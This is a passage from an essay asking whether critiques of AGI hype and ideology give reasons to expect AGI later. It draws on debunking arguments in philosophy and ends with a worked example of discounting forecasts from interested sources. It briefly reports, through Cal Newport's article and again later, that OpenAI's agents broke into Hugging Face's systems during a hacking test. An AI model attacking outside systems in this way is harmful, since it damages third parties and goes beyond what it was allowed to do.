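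Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views. They claim that the ideologies still drive the race to build AGI, that this race serves eugenic ideals more than science, and that researchers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

One of their arguments doesn't depend on the history. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they contend that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific use but can't properly test an undefined one like AGI for safety. An engineer who tests a bridge needs to know what load it should carry, and nobody can specify what AGI should do. This is a serious objection to building AGI, but it gives no reason to expect AGI late, and if companies can build a system they can't test, its early arrival would be more worrying.

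### Brennan's reply

Ozy Brennan answered in the magazine Asterisk by pointing to two men whom Torres and Gebru put in the same bundle. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build an AGI that wouldn't wipe out humanity, and wants to pause AI research indefinitely. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented.

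*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by Brennan, grants that the two share several assumptions: that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, such as that voters should choose their leaders, which a medieval peasant would need to learn before American politics made sense. Brennan objects that Torres treats the background to a debate as a creed that everyone in the debate accepts, when an effective altruist may worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

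Torres had already described the same split to Truthdig, saying that "accelerationists" and "doomers" imagine the same paradise and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. So Torres and Brennan largely agree about who believes what, but disagree about whether this difference is minor. It plainly matters for policy, since Yudkowsky wants to stop what Andreessen wants to speed up. Torres has a better case for treating it as minor when it comes to timelines, because Brennan says both men expect the future to become very strange soon.

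Brennan has some academic support. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) includes Gebru and Torres among sceptics who risk treating ideas about AGI as more uniform than they are.

Brennan's essay deals mostly with Torres's other writings, including their views on nuclear war and economic growth. It weakens the claim that the movements form a single ideology, but it doesn't address the paper's arguments about their descent from eugenics, the funding of AI companies or the difficulty of testing an undefined system.

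Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, since anyone who thinks AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. Brennan says hardly anybody reorganises their life around a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous AI. But more than ten years before the Truthdig conversation, someone told Gebru that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence made preventing it the most important work in the world, because so many future people were at stake.

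### Does the creed produce the dates?

Gebru's acquaintance didn't need AGI to be near, because someone who cares about trillions of future people has reason to worry about AGI even if it arrives in 2150. Of the seven movements, only singularitarianism centres on a forecast, and that forecast doesn't specify a year. Gebru and Torres set out to explain why people want AGI, which isn't enough to explain why they expect it by 2028.

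If the ideology produced short timelines, we would expect its adherents to hold them and outsiders not to. There are exceptions in both directions. The economist Robin Hanson belonged to the extropian circle in the 1990s and later shared a blog with Yudkowsky, but argued in the 2010s that human-level AI would take centuries at the pace experts in the field reported. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, came from none of these movements. In 2023, after seeing what language models could do, he cut his estimate from at least 30 years to between 5 and 20.

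Two people are too few to prove much. Researchers could test the idea better by asking several hundred AI specialists when they expect AGI and whether they have ties to any of the seven movements, then comparing people who do similar work. Gebru and Torres couldn't make this comparison, because they chose their subjects for being prominent in the push for AGI.

The expectation is also older than modern transhumanism. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same year the statistician I. J. Good described how an intelligent machine might design a better one, and so on. Simon was wrong, which is a reason to be wary of the field's forecasts, but his prediction can't have come from an institute that opened a generation later. Gebru might answer that eugenic thinking had been present in AI since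 its founders. If so, it was present through decades when most researchers thought human-level AI was remote, so it can't easily explain why their estimates shortened in the 2020s.

The claim about money holds up better. Besides Tallinn's early investment, Anthropic got about $500 million in 2022 from Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known effective altruist in business, through his company FTX. But Microsoft alone committed a reported $10 billion to OpenAI in January 2023, and no one thinks its shareholders are cosmists. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that profit drives Microsoft and Google but calls the TESCREAL bundle "no less integral" to the race. That claim about the bundle is most plausible for the early years, when few ordinary investors took AGI seriously.

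The more the believers' money mattered, the more it sped up the research. So a critic who says a creed launched the race to AGI is giving a reason to expect AGI sooner than it would have come without the creed.

### Three things "ideology" can mean

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss separated three ways in which a set of beliefs can be ideological in the bad sense:

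- It may be false in content. This covers beliefs that lack support, and also those that present something people have decided as a fact of nature.
- It may serve domination, by helping one group to keep power over another.
- It may have a tainted origin, as when people hold a belief because of their social position or a motive they couldn't admit to.

The charge that a belief is ideological bears directly on its truth only if it means that the belief's content is false. A belief can help some people dominate others and still be true. If peasants believe that the king's cavalry will crush any revolt, the belief keeps the king on his throne, and it may also be accurate. A tainted origin can weaken a person's grounds for a belief under some conditions, which philosophers study in the theory of debunking, but the belief may still be true.

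Gebru and Torres argue mostly from origin, tracing the pursuit of AGI back to eugenics. They argue from domination when they say that talk of AGI lets companies describe themselves as guardians of humanity while escaping blame for the products they sell. Their point about testing addresses content, but only the promise that AGI will be safe. A reader could therefore accept nearly everything in the paper and still expect AGI in 2028.

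### AGI as a myth

Other critics say less about particular movements and describe AGI as a story that a whole industry tells. Their terms, such as "mythology", "illusion" and "fiction", suggest that the story is false, but much of their evidence is about its effects.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the concentration of power in the technology industry, published a chapter on "AGI mythology" in 2025. It is a policy essay based on executives' statements, press reports, academic work and the history of earlier government programmes, with no systematic sample. The institute asks who gains from talk of AGI, and finds that such talk attracts investment, gives governments an excuse for inaction, and makes technologists seem like experts on subjects that nurses or teachers understand better. One example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who argued that people won't organise themselves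 to solve climate change, so it is better to build the data centres and hope that AGI will solve it.

All of that concerns domination. For the claim that AGI isn't near, AI Now cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is the right kind of evidence, because it comes from people who know the technology, and many of them don't work for the companies. But the question was only about current approaches, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect somebody to find a better method within five years. The results also date from March 2025, well before the faster progress that METR estimated in 2026.

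AI Now's historical example has a similar weakness. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed to deliver the broad advances in machine intelligence it had promised. AI Now says that the programme, like today's, depended on more computing power and data. If so, its failure is weak evidence about a period in which developers have many millions of times more of both. AI Now also exaggerates the companies' claims. It says they constantly assert that AGI is "months or weeks away", but the forecasts it goes on to cite are for two years, or for five to ten.

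Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, deals more directly with content. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy, he calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology. He analyzes the concept of AGI he finds in the debate about its dangers and argues that it combines several mistakes: that a machine's intelligence could be general without limit, that the machine would have its own desires and a wish to survive, and that superior calculation would give it unlimited power.

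If Mueller is right, some predictions of catastrophe are badly founded. A machine that depends on people for electricity and spare parts isn't all-powerful, however well it reasons. But most of Mueller's objections concern whether AGI would be deadly. Only the objection to unlimited generality concerns whether AGI is near, and a forecast that AI will do the work of a company's software engineers doesn't require unlimited generality.

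*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of why AGI hype lasts. On its account, ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. Hardly anyone can check that promise now, so investors can stay enthusiastic for decades. The paper interprets statements and documents from prominent people in the field, but doesn't explain how the author selected them. It sorts the uncertainties about AGI into nine kinds, including what the term means, when AGI will arrive, what it will be worth and who will govern it. It argues that venture capitalists profit from keeping these uncertainties unresolved.

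Belsunces Gonçalves writes that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, and that the horizon is always receding. The dates in the paper don't show this:

| Who, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2011 | A 50% chance of AGI by 2028 |
| Sam Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days", so perhaps 2030 to 2033 |
| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | Possibly as early as 2026, possibly much later |
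| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, June 2025 | AGI will begin to happen in 2030 |

In 2011, Legg's forecast was 17 years ahead, while Hassabis's in 2025 was five years ahead. If forecasters had kept pushing the date back as time passed, the 2025 forecasts would have been about as far ahead as Legg's. The paper doesn't compare each executive's forecasts with his company's funding rounds, which would be necessary to test the link with funding.

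The paper also shows what can go wrong when a critic's argument requires everyone to share an ideology. Belsunces Gonçalves traces AGI to "cyberlibertarians", who reject democratic regulation of technology, and counts Yudkowsky and Hinton among them. But Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to stop AI development, and Hinton has called himself a socialist. More seriously, the paper says that AGI works as a fiction precisely because it isn't technically feasible. It cites other authors for this claim without arguing for it, and elsewhere treats AGI's feasibility as highly controversial. If AGI turns out to be feasible, the paper's account of venture capital might still hold, but it would be wrong to call AGI a fiction.

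Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, works on a much smaller scale and describes the method more fully. The material is two essays from the autumn of 2024: Altman's "The Intelligence Age", of about a thousand words, and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", ten times as long. Barkett reads them using critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording and omissions support someone's authority, and finds that they make the same four moves:

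- They refuse the role of prophet and then take it. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then suggests that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10.
- They present AGI as the next stage of history. When Altman writes that "deep learning worked", he leaves out everyone who chose it and paid for it.
- They mention risks that then change nothing in the argument.
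- They describe a future that nobody could reach without the companies, while hardly mentioning that these are businesses.

Barkett concludes that the companies' position pushes their leaders towards this kind of writing, whatever their personalities. That is mainly a claim about domination, because the essays help private firms decide everyone else's future. It bears on the essays' content only in that AGI isn't inevitable if it depends on people's decisions, though it might still be likely by 2028 if nobody decides to stop it. Barkett says outright that the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong.

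Two texts are weak evidence for a claim about structure. Barkett considers whether the similarity comes from imitation or shared market pressure, but not whether both men had seen the same experimental results and drawn similar conclusions. It would help to compare the texts with an essay on the same theme by a scientist with no company. If the same moves appeared there, the companies' position couldn't explain them.

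### Cynics and believers

Critics often make the marketing charge and the ideology charge together, but the two differ in what they assume the speaker believes. The cynical form of the marketing charge is that an executive says AGI is near whether or not he believes it, while the ideology charge requires that he believe it. Coxon's lost equity and Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his are evidence against cynicism, but they are also what we would expect from a believer.

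In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, attributes the attack on Hugging Face to ideology rather than hype. He thinks that OpenAI ran a reckless experiment because its staff saw a hacking test as a milestone towards superintelligence, and that people who believe humanity's fate depends on a race care less about what they damage. He allows that a planned share listing may have added pressure. But the more he talked to sources connected to the companies, the more he came to think that futurist ideas drove much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour.

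Newport doesn't name these sources, so readers can't judge how much they saw. He separately claims that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that simply scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He rightly doesn't base this claim on the engineers' faith, since they could be zealots and still know how to build superintelligence.

Private records would be the best way to tell a cynic from a believer. An executive who tells the public that AGI will arrive in 2028 but tells his board 2045 is a cynic. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. That matches what Altman was saying in public, but he was writing to a rich man known to fear AI, and he wanted his support. A message from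 September 2017 is better evidence. In it, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they worried about an AGI dictatorship and that the structure he proposed could make him the dictator. People who regarded AGI as a fundraising story would have been unlikely to risk offending their main donor over who would control it. The emails suggest that the founders took AGI seriously, though not that they had good grounds for any particular date.

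Another test is what makes a forecaster change the date. A cynic should change it when the company needs money, while a dogmatist should keep it, or find a new excuse for it, when the evidence contradicts it. Gebru and Torres would presumably place Kokotajlo inside the bundle, but his dates respond to evidence, however much the movements he came from influenced him. He moved his dates later during 2025, when progress looked slower than he had expected, and earlier in 2026, after new measurements from METR.

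Both charges can be true of one company. Its researchers may believe in AGI while its sales staff say whatever closes a deal, and an executive may sincerely hold a belief that he would have examined harder if it had cost him money. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that venture capitalists encourage founders to overpromise. A founder who believes the promise will make it more convincingly, and if investors keep choosing such founders, the industry will fill up with sincere believers for commercial reasons.

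A critic can't call the same statement by the same person a lie when he profits from it and a delusion when he doesn't. If the speaker is lying, the listener can ignore his predicted date, because it gives no information about what he thinks. A sincere prediction is at least his real opinion, so the listener has to ask how he formed it and how many of his colleagues formed theirs separately. If a company mostly hires people who already expect superhuman AI, a hundred employees who expect it provide much less evidence than a hundred people who reached that view independently.

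## When the origin of a belief counts against it

The charges of marketing, regulatory capture and ideology all explain why people say or think that AGI is near. Such an explanation can be correct without giving anyone a reason to change their mind about when AGI will arrive. Philosophers have worked out when explanations like these do give a reason, mostly in debates about religion and morality.

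Suppose a nurse reads 39°C off a thermometer and concludes that her patient has a fever. A colleague then tells her that the thermometer broke last week and always shows 39°C. She has lost her evidence of a fever without gaining any evidence that the patient is well. She would be wrong to write "normal" on his chart before taking his temperature with a working thermometer.

Writing "normal" would commit the genetic fallacy. *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan 2019) credits Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen with coining the term in 1934. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the question of how someone came to a theory from the question of whether the theory is justified. He was writing in Istanbul, where he had fled after losing his post in Berlin in 1933, and he seems to have been answering the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his, for their "Jewish origin".

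Reichenbach's distinction is sound, but the origin of a belief can still be a reason to give it up. The nurse was right to give up hers, even though her colleague told her only where it came from and nothing about the patient.

### Kahane's schema

A debunking argument concludes that a belief is unjustified because the process that produced it doesn't track the truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, was mainly interested in whether evolution undermines our moral beliefs, but he gave a general form for such arguments. Slightly reworded, it runs:

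1. Causal premise: X explains why a person, S, believes that p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth about p.
3. Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

The simplest case is a person who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Kahane's more lifelike example is a doting mother who would admire whatever her son did. Similarly, critics of AI companies often think an executive would say AGI was near no matter what his engineers had found.

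The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but nobody doubts relativity for that reason. A cause unrelated to truth debunks a belief only if it explains the belief so fully that nothing that tracks the truth played a part.

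Kahane also discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease started Marx thinking, he might then have looked for reasons, found good ones and kept the theory because of them. Or his wish to believe the theory might have shaped his reasons too, which would make them rationalisations. Similarly, a critic who traces a forecaster's interest in AGI to one of the movements that Gebru and Torres describe has shown only how the interest began, and still has to show that the movement shaped how the forecaster reads the data.

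Often an influence that doesn't track the truth explains part of a belief, and good evidence explains the rest. Kahane thinks we should then treat the belief as proportionally less justified rather than reject it.

The S in the schema is a particular person, and the argument applies to that person's belief. Kahane distinguishes whether the belief is justified from whether it could be justified. Thousands of people believe that AGI is near, for different reasons, so the claim that near timelines are hype doesn't debunk anyone's belief until the critic says whose belief is in question and what it is based on.

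Debunking can apply to both sides of a dispute. A translator whose living depends on machines remaining worse at translation has a strong wish to believe they will, and an author who sells books about AI hype has some interest in there being a lot of it. Kahane warns debunkers to check their own views for similar influences first. His example is Peter Singer, who traces common opinions about abortion and euthanasia to two thousand years of Christianity, though Nietzsche would have traced Singer's own utilitarianism to Christianity too.

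### Rebutting and undercutting reasons

John Pollock gave philosophers terms for what happened to the nurse. He developed them in works published from 1967 onwards, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. He started from reasons that create a presumption which further information can overturn. For example, a vase looking red is normally a reason to think it is red. Two kinds of discovery could overturn that presumption.

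Suppose a viewer believes a vase is red because it looks red. If the potter says she glazed it white, the viewer has a rebutting reason, which supports the opposite conclusion. If the viewer instead notices red lamps shining on the shelf, that is an undercutting reason. The lamps are no evidence that the vase is white, since red vases look red under red lamps too, but they mean that the vase's appearance is no longer good evidence of its colour. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock remarked that people who study this sort of reasoning had sometimes overlooked undercutting reasons altogether.

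People who argue about AI also overlook undercutting reasons when they take "that is no reason to believe it" to mean "it is false". Suppose somebody expects AGI soon because METR finds that AI can complete longer and longer software tasks. If the tasks stopped getting longer for a year, that would be a rebutting reason. If the models turned out to have seen the test tasks during training, that would be an undercutting reason, because the finding would be weaker evidence of fast progress but progress might still be as fast as it had seemed. Learning that a speaker has a motive normally undercuts in the same way, by weakening their testimony without showing that their claim is false.

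A belief's origin counts against it when the source does worse than chance. In a footnote, Srinivasan imagines getting a belief from an all-knowing deity who always lies, in which case the origin proves the belief false. AI companies could be a much weaker example. If they talked most about AGI when their research was stalling, to stop investors from leaving, each announcement would be mild evidence that AGI was further off than it had seemed. A critic who wants to argue from companies' motives that AGI will arrive late could try to show this pattern by comparing executives' statements with measured progress. The events of 2026 don't support that argument, because Amodei wrote his warning in a year when, by METR's estimate, his company was progressing about twice as fast as before.

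### Does learning the cause add anything?

Roger White (2010) doubts that information about a belief's cause counts against the belief on its own. *You just believe that because* begins with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. If asked why he believes it, he can answer that he remembers the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief, but it is also his evidence. So someone who says "you just believe that because of X" may only be naming the person's reason.

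The troubling cases are those in which X is not a reason at all. G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher, chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by meaning alone from sentences whose truth depends on the world. People who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. White thinks Cohen should be bothered that intelligent people with the same evidence came to the opposite view, and that Oxford's influence on him gives him no further reason for doubt.

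Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies with a thought experiment. You watch a short video and then read some data about whether pets help chronically ill patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a dog. The experimenters then email you to say that they put hidden cues in half of the videos to make viewers read the data in a particular way, and that everyone who watched those videos found the data compelling. They can't tell you whether your video had the cues.

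You should now be less sure about the dog. You can't reason that because pet therapy works and you believe it does, you were lucky enough to see the harmless video. The email is bad news even if nobody disagrees with you. Vavova adds that a lack of dissent would not be reassuring if a dictator had brainwashed an entire population. She concludes that disagreement and irrelevant influence are both evidence of error, and that neither reduces to the other.

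The email matters because it makes error probable. The experimenter might also have been influenced by hidden cues, as anyone might, but she has no particular reason to think so. Vavova therefore proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led them to it. Vavova rejects a stricter rule that would demand independent reason to think that one is *not* mistaken. That rule would require people to give up almost every belief, since nobody can independently prove that they aren't a brain in a vat.

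Vavova's test works well for people who build AI. An engineer at an AI company who expects AGI by 2030 might learn that he would probably have expected it much later if he had gone to work for a bank. He can't conclude much from that alone. He should set aside his views on AGI and ask whether his workplace makes people better or worse at judging such questions. He may recall that managers hired enthusiasts, that doubters tended to leave, and that his shares are worth more if AGI is near. He may also recall that staff use new models months before the public does, which gives them a real advantage. Cohen had no comparable reason to think Oxford was the better place to learn the truth about his distinction, so Vavova thinks he had to revise his belief. She allows that he could have kept his confidence if, for example, Harvard's leading philosopher had been so charismatic that students there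 followed him blindly.

Vavova gives no formula for how much to revise a belief. The amount depends on how strong the reason for suspicion is and how badly the influence distorts judgement. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, sides with her against White on the main point. He argues, for example, that when a theist learns that her faith is due to her upbringing, this information can by itself reduce her justification.

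Vavova has the better argument for this topic, because hiring and share options could mislead everyone at a company, leaving no one inside to disagree. But White's doubt is a useful check on lazy uses of the charge. "You only think that because you live in San Francisco" is not an objection until someone explains why living there makes people worse at forecasting.

### What a genealogy can do besides debunk

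Srinivasan doubts that this kind of argument can work against an opponent who stands firm. A critic might say that Srinivasan holds her feminist beliefs because of a left-wing education, and that with a different education she would have believed something else. She would answer that she reflects on women's experiences, including her own, rather than simply believing what her teachers told her. She thinks nobody can settle which description of her method is right without first deciding whether her beliefs are justified, which was the original question. The principles such critics rely on also have accidental origins. She notes that philosophers are much more likely to accept one of the most promising of these principles if they trained recently at Oxford.

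The same dispute arises over AI. A critic says that a forecaster's method is to believe what his friends believe, and the forecaster says that it is to extrapolate from data. But some forecasts, unlike moral beliefs, can be checked against what happens. If the forecaster also predicts what models will be able to do in six months, people who disagree about 2030 can still agree on how well his method performed. Srinivasan's pessimism applies more strongly to someone who makes only distant predictions.

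Srinivasan thinks a genealogy can also show what a way of describing the world does, including whose power it protects, whether or not it debunks a belief. The historian Samuel Moyn, for example, argues that talk of human rights spread in the 1970s partly because it helped to justify Western intervention in former colonies, while leaving room for huge inequality. He can be right even if people do have human rights. Once readers see that other people brought a description into use, they may also see that they could replace it. Srinivasan calls this "worldmaking", and one of her examples is the feminist campaign to make people recognise rape within marriage.

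Gebru and Torres's history of AGI works better as a genealogy of this kind than as a debunking argument. It fits Geuss's account of beliefs that serve domination. It shows who benefits when legislators treat AGI as inevitable, and that people chose to pursue AGI when they could have built something else.

Worldmaking complicates forecasts because a critic can help make a forecast false without showing that it was a bad one. If a critic persuaded investors that their expectation of AGI was a creed, and the investors stopped paying for data centres, AGI would probably come later.

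### Three believers in the timing premise

Ruth, Omar and Ines all accept a version of the timing premise. They believe that dangerously capable AI will probably exist by 2030.

Ruth believes it because Sam Altman expects AI to surpass human intelligence by then. She has read nothing else on the subject. In Kahane's schema, X is Altman's word, so the causal premise is true. The epistemic premise is that Altman's public statements about dates don't track the truth. His interest in impressing investors makes a fair case for that premise. Proof that he is sincere wouldn't be enough to justify Ruth's belief, since sincere people can be unreliable.

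White's doubt doesn't protect her belief either. Altman's word is both the cause of her belief and her evidence for it, as the name Owen was for White. Her reasoning assumes that Altman would be unlikely to say this if it weren't true. His interest directly undercuts that assumption, much as learning that Tom's family gives the name Owen to girls would undercut White's belief.

The critique may leave Ruth some support for her belief. Altman sees unreleased results, and if they influence what he says at all, his word is still some evidence. But like the car buyer who had only the seller's word, she should go most of the way back to what she would have thought without Altman's. For someone who has read nothing else, that is closer to having no idea than to "2080" or "never".

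She can't repair the damage by counting AI company employees who agree with Altman if the companies hire people who already expect AGI. Kahane cites a similar point by the philosopher Tim Mulgan about a famous thought experiment, a machine that would give its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Almost all philosophers agree that the example refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates find it unconvincing, but few of those students become philosophers, so the philosophers' agreement may only reflect who enters the profession.

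Omar reasons from METR's measurements. He starts from software tasks that take a skilled person one working day and assumes that an AI able to finish a year-long project alone would be dangerous. A working year is about 250 days, so the tasks have to double in length about eight times. At four months per doubling, that takes 32 months, from December 2026 to August 2029. When he used the older estimate of five and a half months, he got August 2030. His date changes when the measurements do, unlike the doting mother's opinion of her son.

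If an advertisement frightened Omar into first looking up the data, that makes no difference, just as Einstein's lack of musical talent makes none. A critic might instead criticize METR, as Gebru did when she said that it gets money from effective altruists. That money may explain why METR exists, and why it measures the length of software tasks rather than the wages of data workers. But it would debunk Omar's belief only if it explained the results, so that METR would have reported a four-month doubling time however the models performed, and nobody has shown that.

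Omar could easily be wrong. Tidy software tasks may be a poor guide to messy ones, the trend may not continue, and an AI that can finish a long project may be less dangerous than he assumes. A critic can raise these objections to his reasoning without knowing anyone's motives.

Ines also reasons from measurements, but she takes hers from what the companies publish. She reads the test scores released with each new model, and she was impressed by Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its own research. Even if every number is accurate, she still has a problem, because the companies chose which numbers she would see.

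Imagine that a company runs 20 tests on a new model. The model does better than the old one on eight, about the same on nine and worse on three, and the company publishes the eight. Ines sees improvement on every test she reads about. She would have seen much the same if the model had improved on all 20, so she can't tell which happened. The company's motive has affected her evidence without anyone stating a falsehood. Similarly, Anthropic might never have published its graph if the line had been flat. A motive could also affect the evidence earlier, when staff decide what to measure, or later, when they decide how long to wait before releasing a disappointing result.

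In a measured example from medicine, Erick Turner and colleagues in 2008 compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the full set that companies had registered with the American drug regulator. The regulator judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those in the published literature appeared positive. Most of the unfavourable trials were never published, and journal articles presented several others as successes. Selective publication and reporting made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were, but in the complete data each drug still did better than a placebo. Doctors who had read only the journals therefore overestimated the drugs' benefit, though they were right that the drugs worked.

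Ines may be in a similar position. A real success still counts when failures go unreported. If a company publishes a correct proof, the theorem holds however many earlier attempts failed, and OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face's systems, whatever they failed to do in other tests. Ines can therefore trust accurate reports about what AI has managed at least once. Conclusions about how reliably it performs, and how broadly and quickly it is improving, depend on the results she can't see, so she should be much more careful with them, and with timelines, which are mostly conclusions of this kind.

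She also can't assume the missing results are all disappointing. A company may withhold a strong result to keep it from competitors or to avoid alarming a regulator. A critic who says the published evidence is biased should say in which direction and why.

Omar would share some of Ines's difficulty if METR could test only the models that companies chose to lend it. Ines could reduce that difficulty by preferring tests that outsiders selected, or tests where the company promised, before it knew the results, to publish them.

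### Would this debunk every paid expert?

If Altman's stake in AI makes his claims about it less credible, it may seem that nobody should believe oncologists, climate scientists or engineers either. Oncologists earn their living from treating cancer, climate scientists depend on grants, and engineers charge for certifying bridges.

But being paid for a judgment doesn't necessarily make it unreliable. That depends on whether the expert would earn as much by giving the opposite answer, and on what happens to her if she is wrong. The engineer gets the same fee whether she passes or fails a bridge, and she may lose her licence if she passes one that falls down, so she has a financial reason to be right. Vavova's principle leads to the same conclusion, because the mere possibility of bias is not a reason to think that the engineer has made a mistake.

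Some experts have a financial stake in what they recommend. A surgeon who charges by the operation, for example, earns more by recommending surgery, so sensible patients get a second opinion. The schema partly applies to such experts, but that is hardly an objection to it, since most of us already discount their advice.

An executive's AGI forecast deserves less trust because a near date is worth more to his company than a distant one, and he faces little penalty for being wrong. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none by the end of 2020, but its share price rose about eightfold that year.

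Other employees of the same company can be much more reliable. If someone predicts the next model's performance so that the company can decide how many chips to order, being too optimistic will cost the company a lot of money. A leaked planning document of that kind would deserve more weight than a podcast, even though the same company paid for both.

### Experts whom the public cannot check

Ignoring motives and looking at the evidence is easy only for people who can understand the evidence. Most people can't assess a training method or follow a long proof, and companies keep some of their best evidence secret. Who is making a claim and what they stand to gain are among the few relevant facts the public can find out. The objection is that if people can't consider where a belief came from, they have to believe whatever the experts say.

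The objection is right that such facts matter. Alex Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* (2023) defends this view for beliefs that suit the people who hold them, such as a billionaire's belief that all taxation is unjust. It argues that this convenience bears on whether a belief is justified, and that attempts to deny this rely on an idealised theory of knowledge. People often can't tell whether they believe something because of an argument or because they want it to be true, and their listeners usually have even less evidence.

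So a lay person is entitled to distrust a company's forecast even if she can't say what is wrong with it. Distrusting it protects her from accepting it on bad grounds, but she still won't know whether it is true.

Treating suspicion as disproof would also make the public easy to fool. If people took every warning from an AI company as a sign that there was nothing to worry about, a company could avoid scrutiny by issuing a warning.

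A more useful response is to investigate further. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) argues that a believer has a reason to do this in "gray cases", where learning about a belief's origin causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Much of this investigation takes no technical training. Ruth could find out whether Altman's earlier predictions came true, and whether anyone expects a near date despite standing to lose money from it.

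## How much to discount a forecast from an interested source

Ruth has a reason to trust Altman's date less. To work out how much less, she should estimate how likely he would be to say that AGI is near if it were, and how likely he would be to say so if it weren't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio of his statement. If the ratio is 1, he was equally likely to say it either way, so his statement is no evidence about whether AGI is near.

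### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose Ruth starts with a 30% probability that AGI is near, meaning that it will arrive by 2030. She asks a professor who gains nothing from either answer. The professor says "near" with probability 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.2 if it isn't.

Imagine 1,000 situations like Ruth's. AGI is near in 300 of them, and the professor says so in 240. It isn't near in the other 700, but the professor says "near" in 140 of those. Ruth therefore hears "near" 380 times, and the forecast is right in 240 of those cases, or about 63%.

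Now suppose Ruth asks an executive who owns many shares in an AI company. He says "near" with probability 0.95 if that is true and 0.80 if it is false. In 1,000 such cases, he would say "near" correctly 285 times and wrongly 560 times, so his answer should raise her estimate only from 30% to about 34%.

Ruth can get the same results faster by using odds. She starts at 3 to 7 and multiplies by the likelihood ratio. The professor's ratio of 4 gives odds of 12 to 7, and the executive's ratio of about 1.2 gives odds of about 3.6 to 7.

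| What Ruth hears | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Ruth's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor: "near" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 63% |
| Professor: "not near" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Executive: "near" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 34% |
| Executive: "not near" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 10% |

If Ruth took the executive for a neutral expert, moved from 30% to 63%, and then found out about his shares, she should go back down to 34%. She has no reason to go below her original 30%, because his motive only weakens his forecast as evidence and is not evidence that the forecast is false.

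Ruth's estimate rises by only 4 points if the executive says AGI is near, but falls by 20 if he says it is not, as much as it would if the professor said so. It could fall further if the executive would admit that AGI was distant only when the evidence was overwhelming. For example, if he had a 0.10 probability of admitting this when AGI was distant and 0.01 when it was near, his admission would lower her estimate to 4%.

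Real statements against interest are seldom so clear-cut. Coxon gave up equity to speak but kept his shares in OpenAI. Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that he has publicly argued for timelines of several decades. Investors in such a company would presumably prefer an earlier date. But Mechanize also builds training environments for AI, and it would have customers for longer if AGI took longer to arrive.

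### Inside knowledge and agreement

The executive's numbers are what we would expect if he answered "near" because of his interest three times in four, and answered as the professor would the rest of the time. This account helps in assessing two common replies to the charge of hype.

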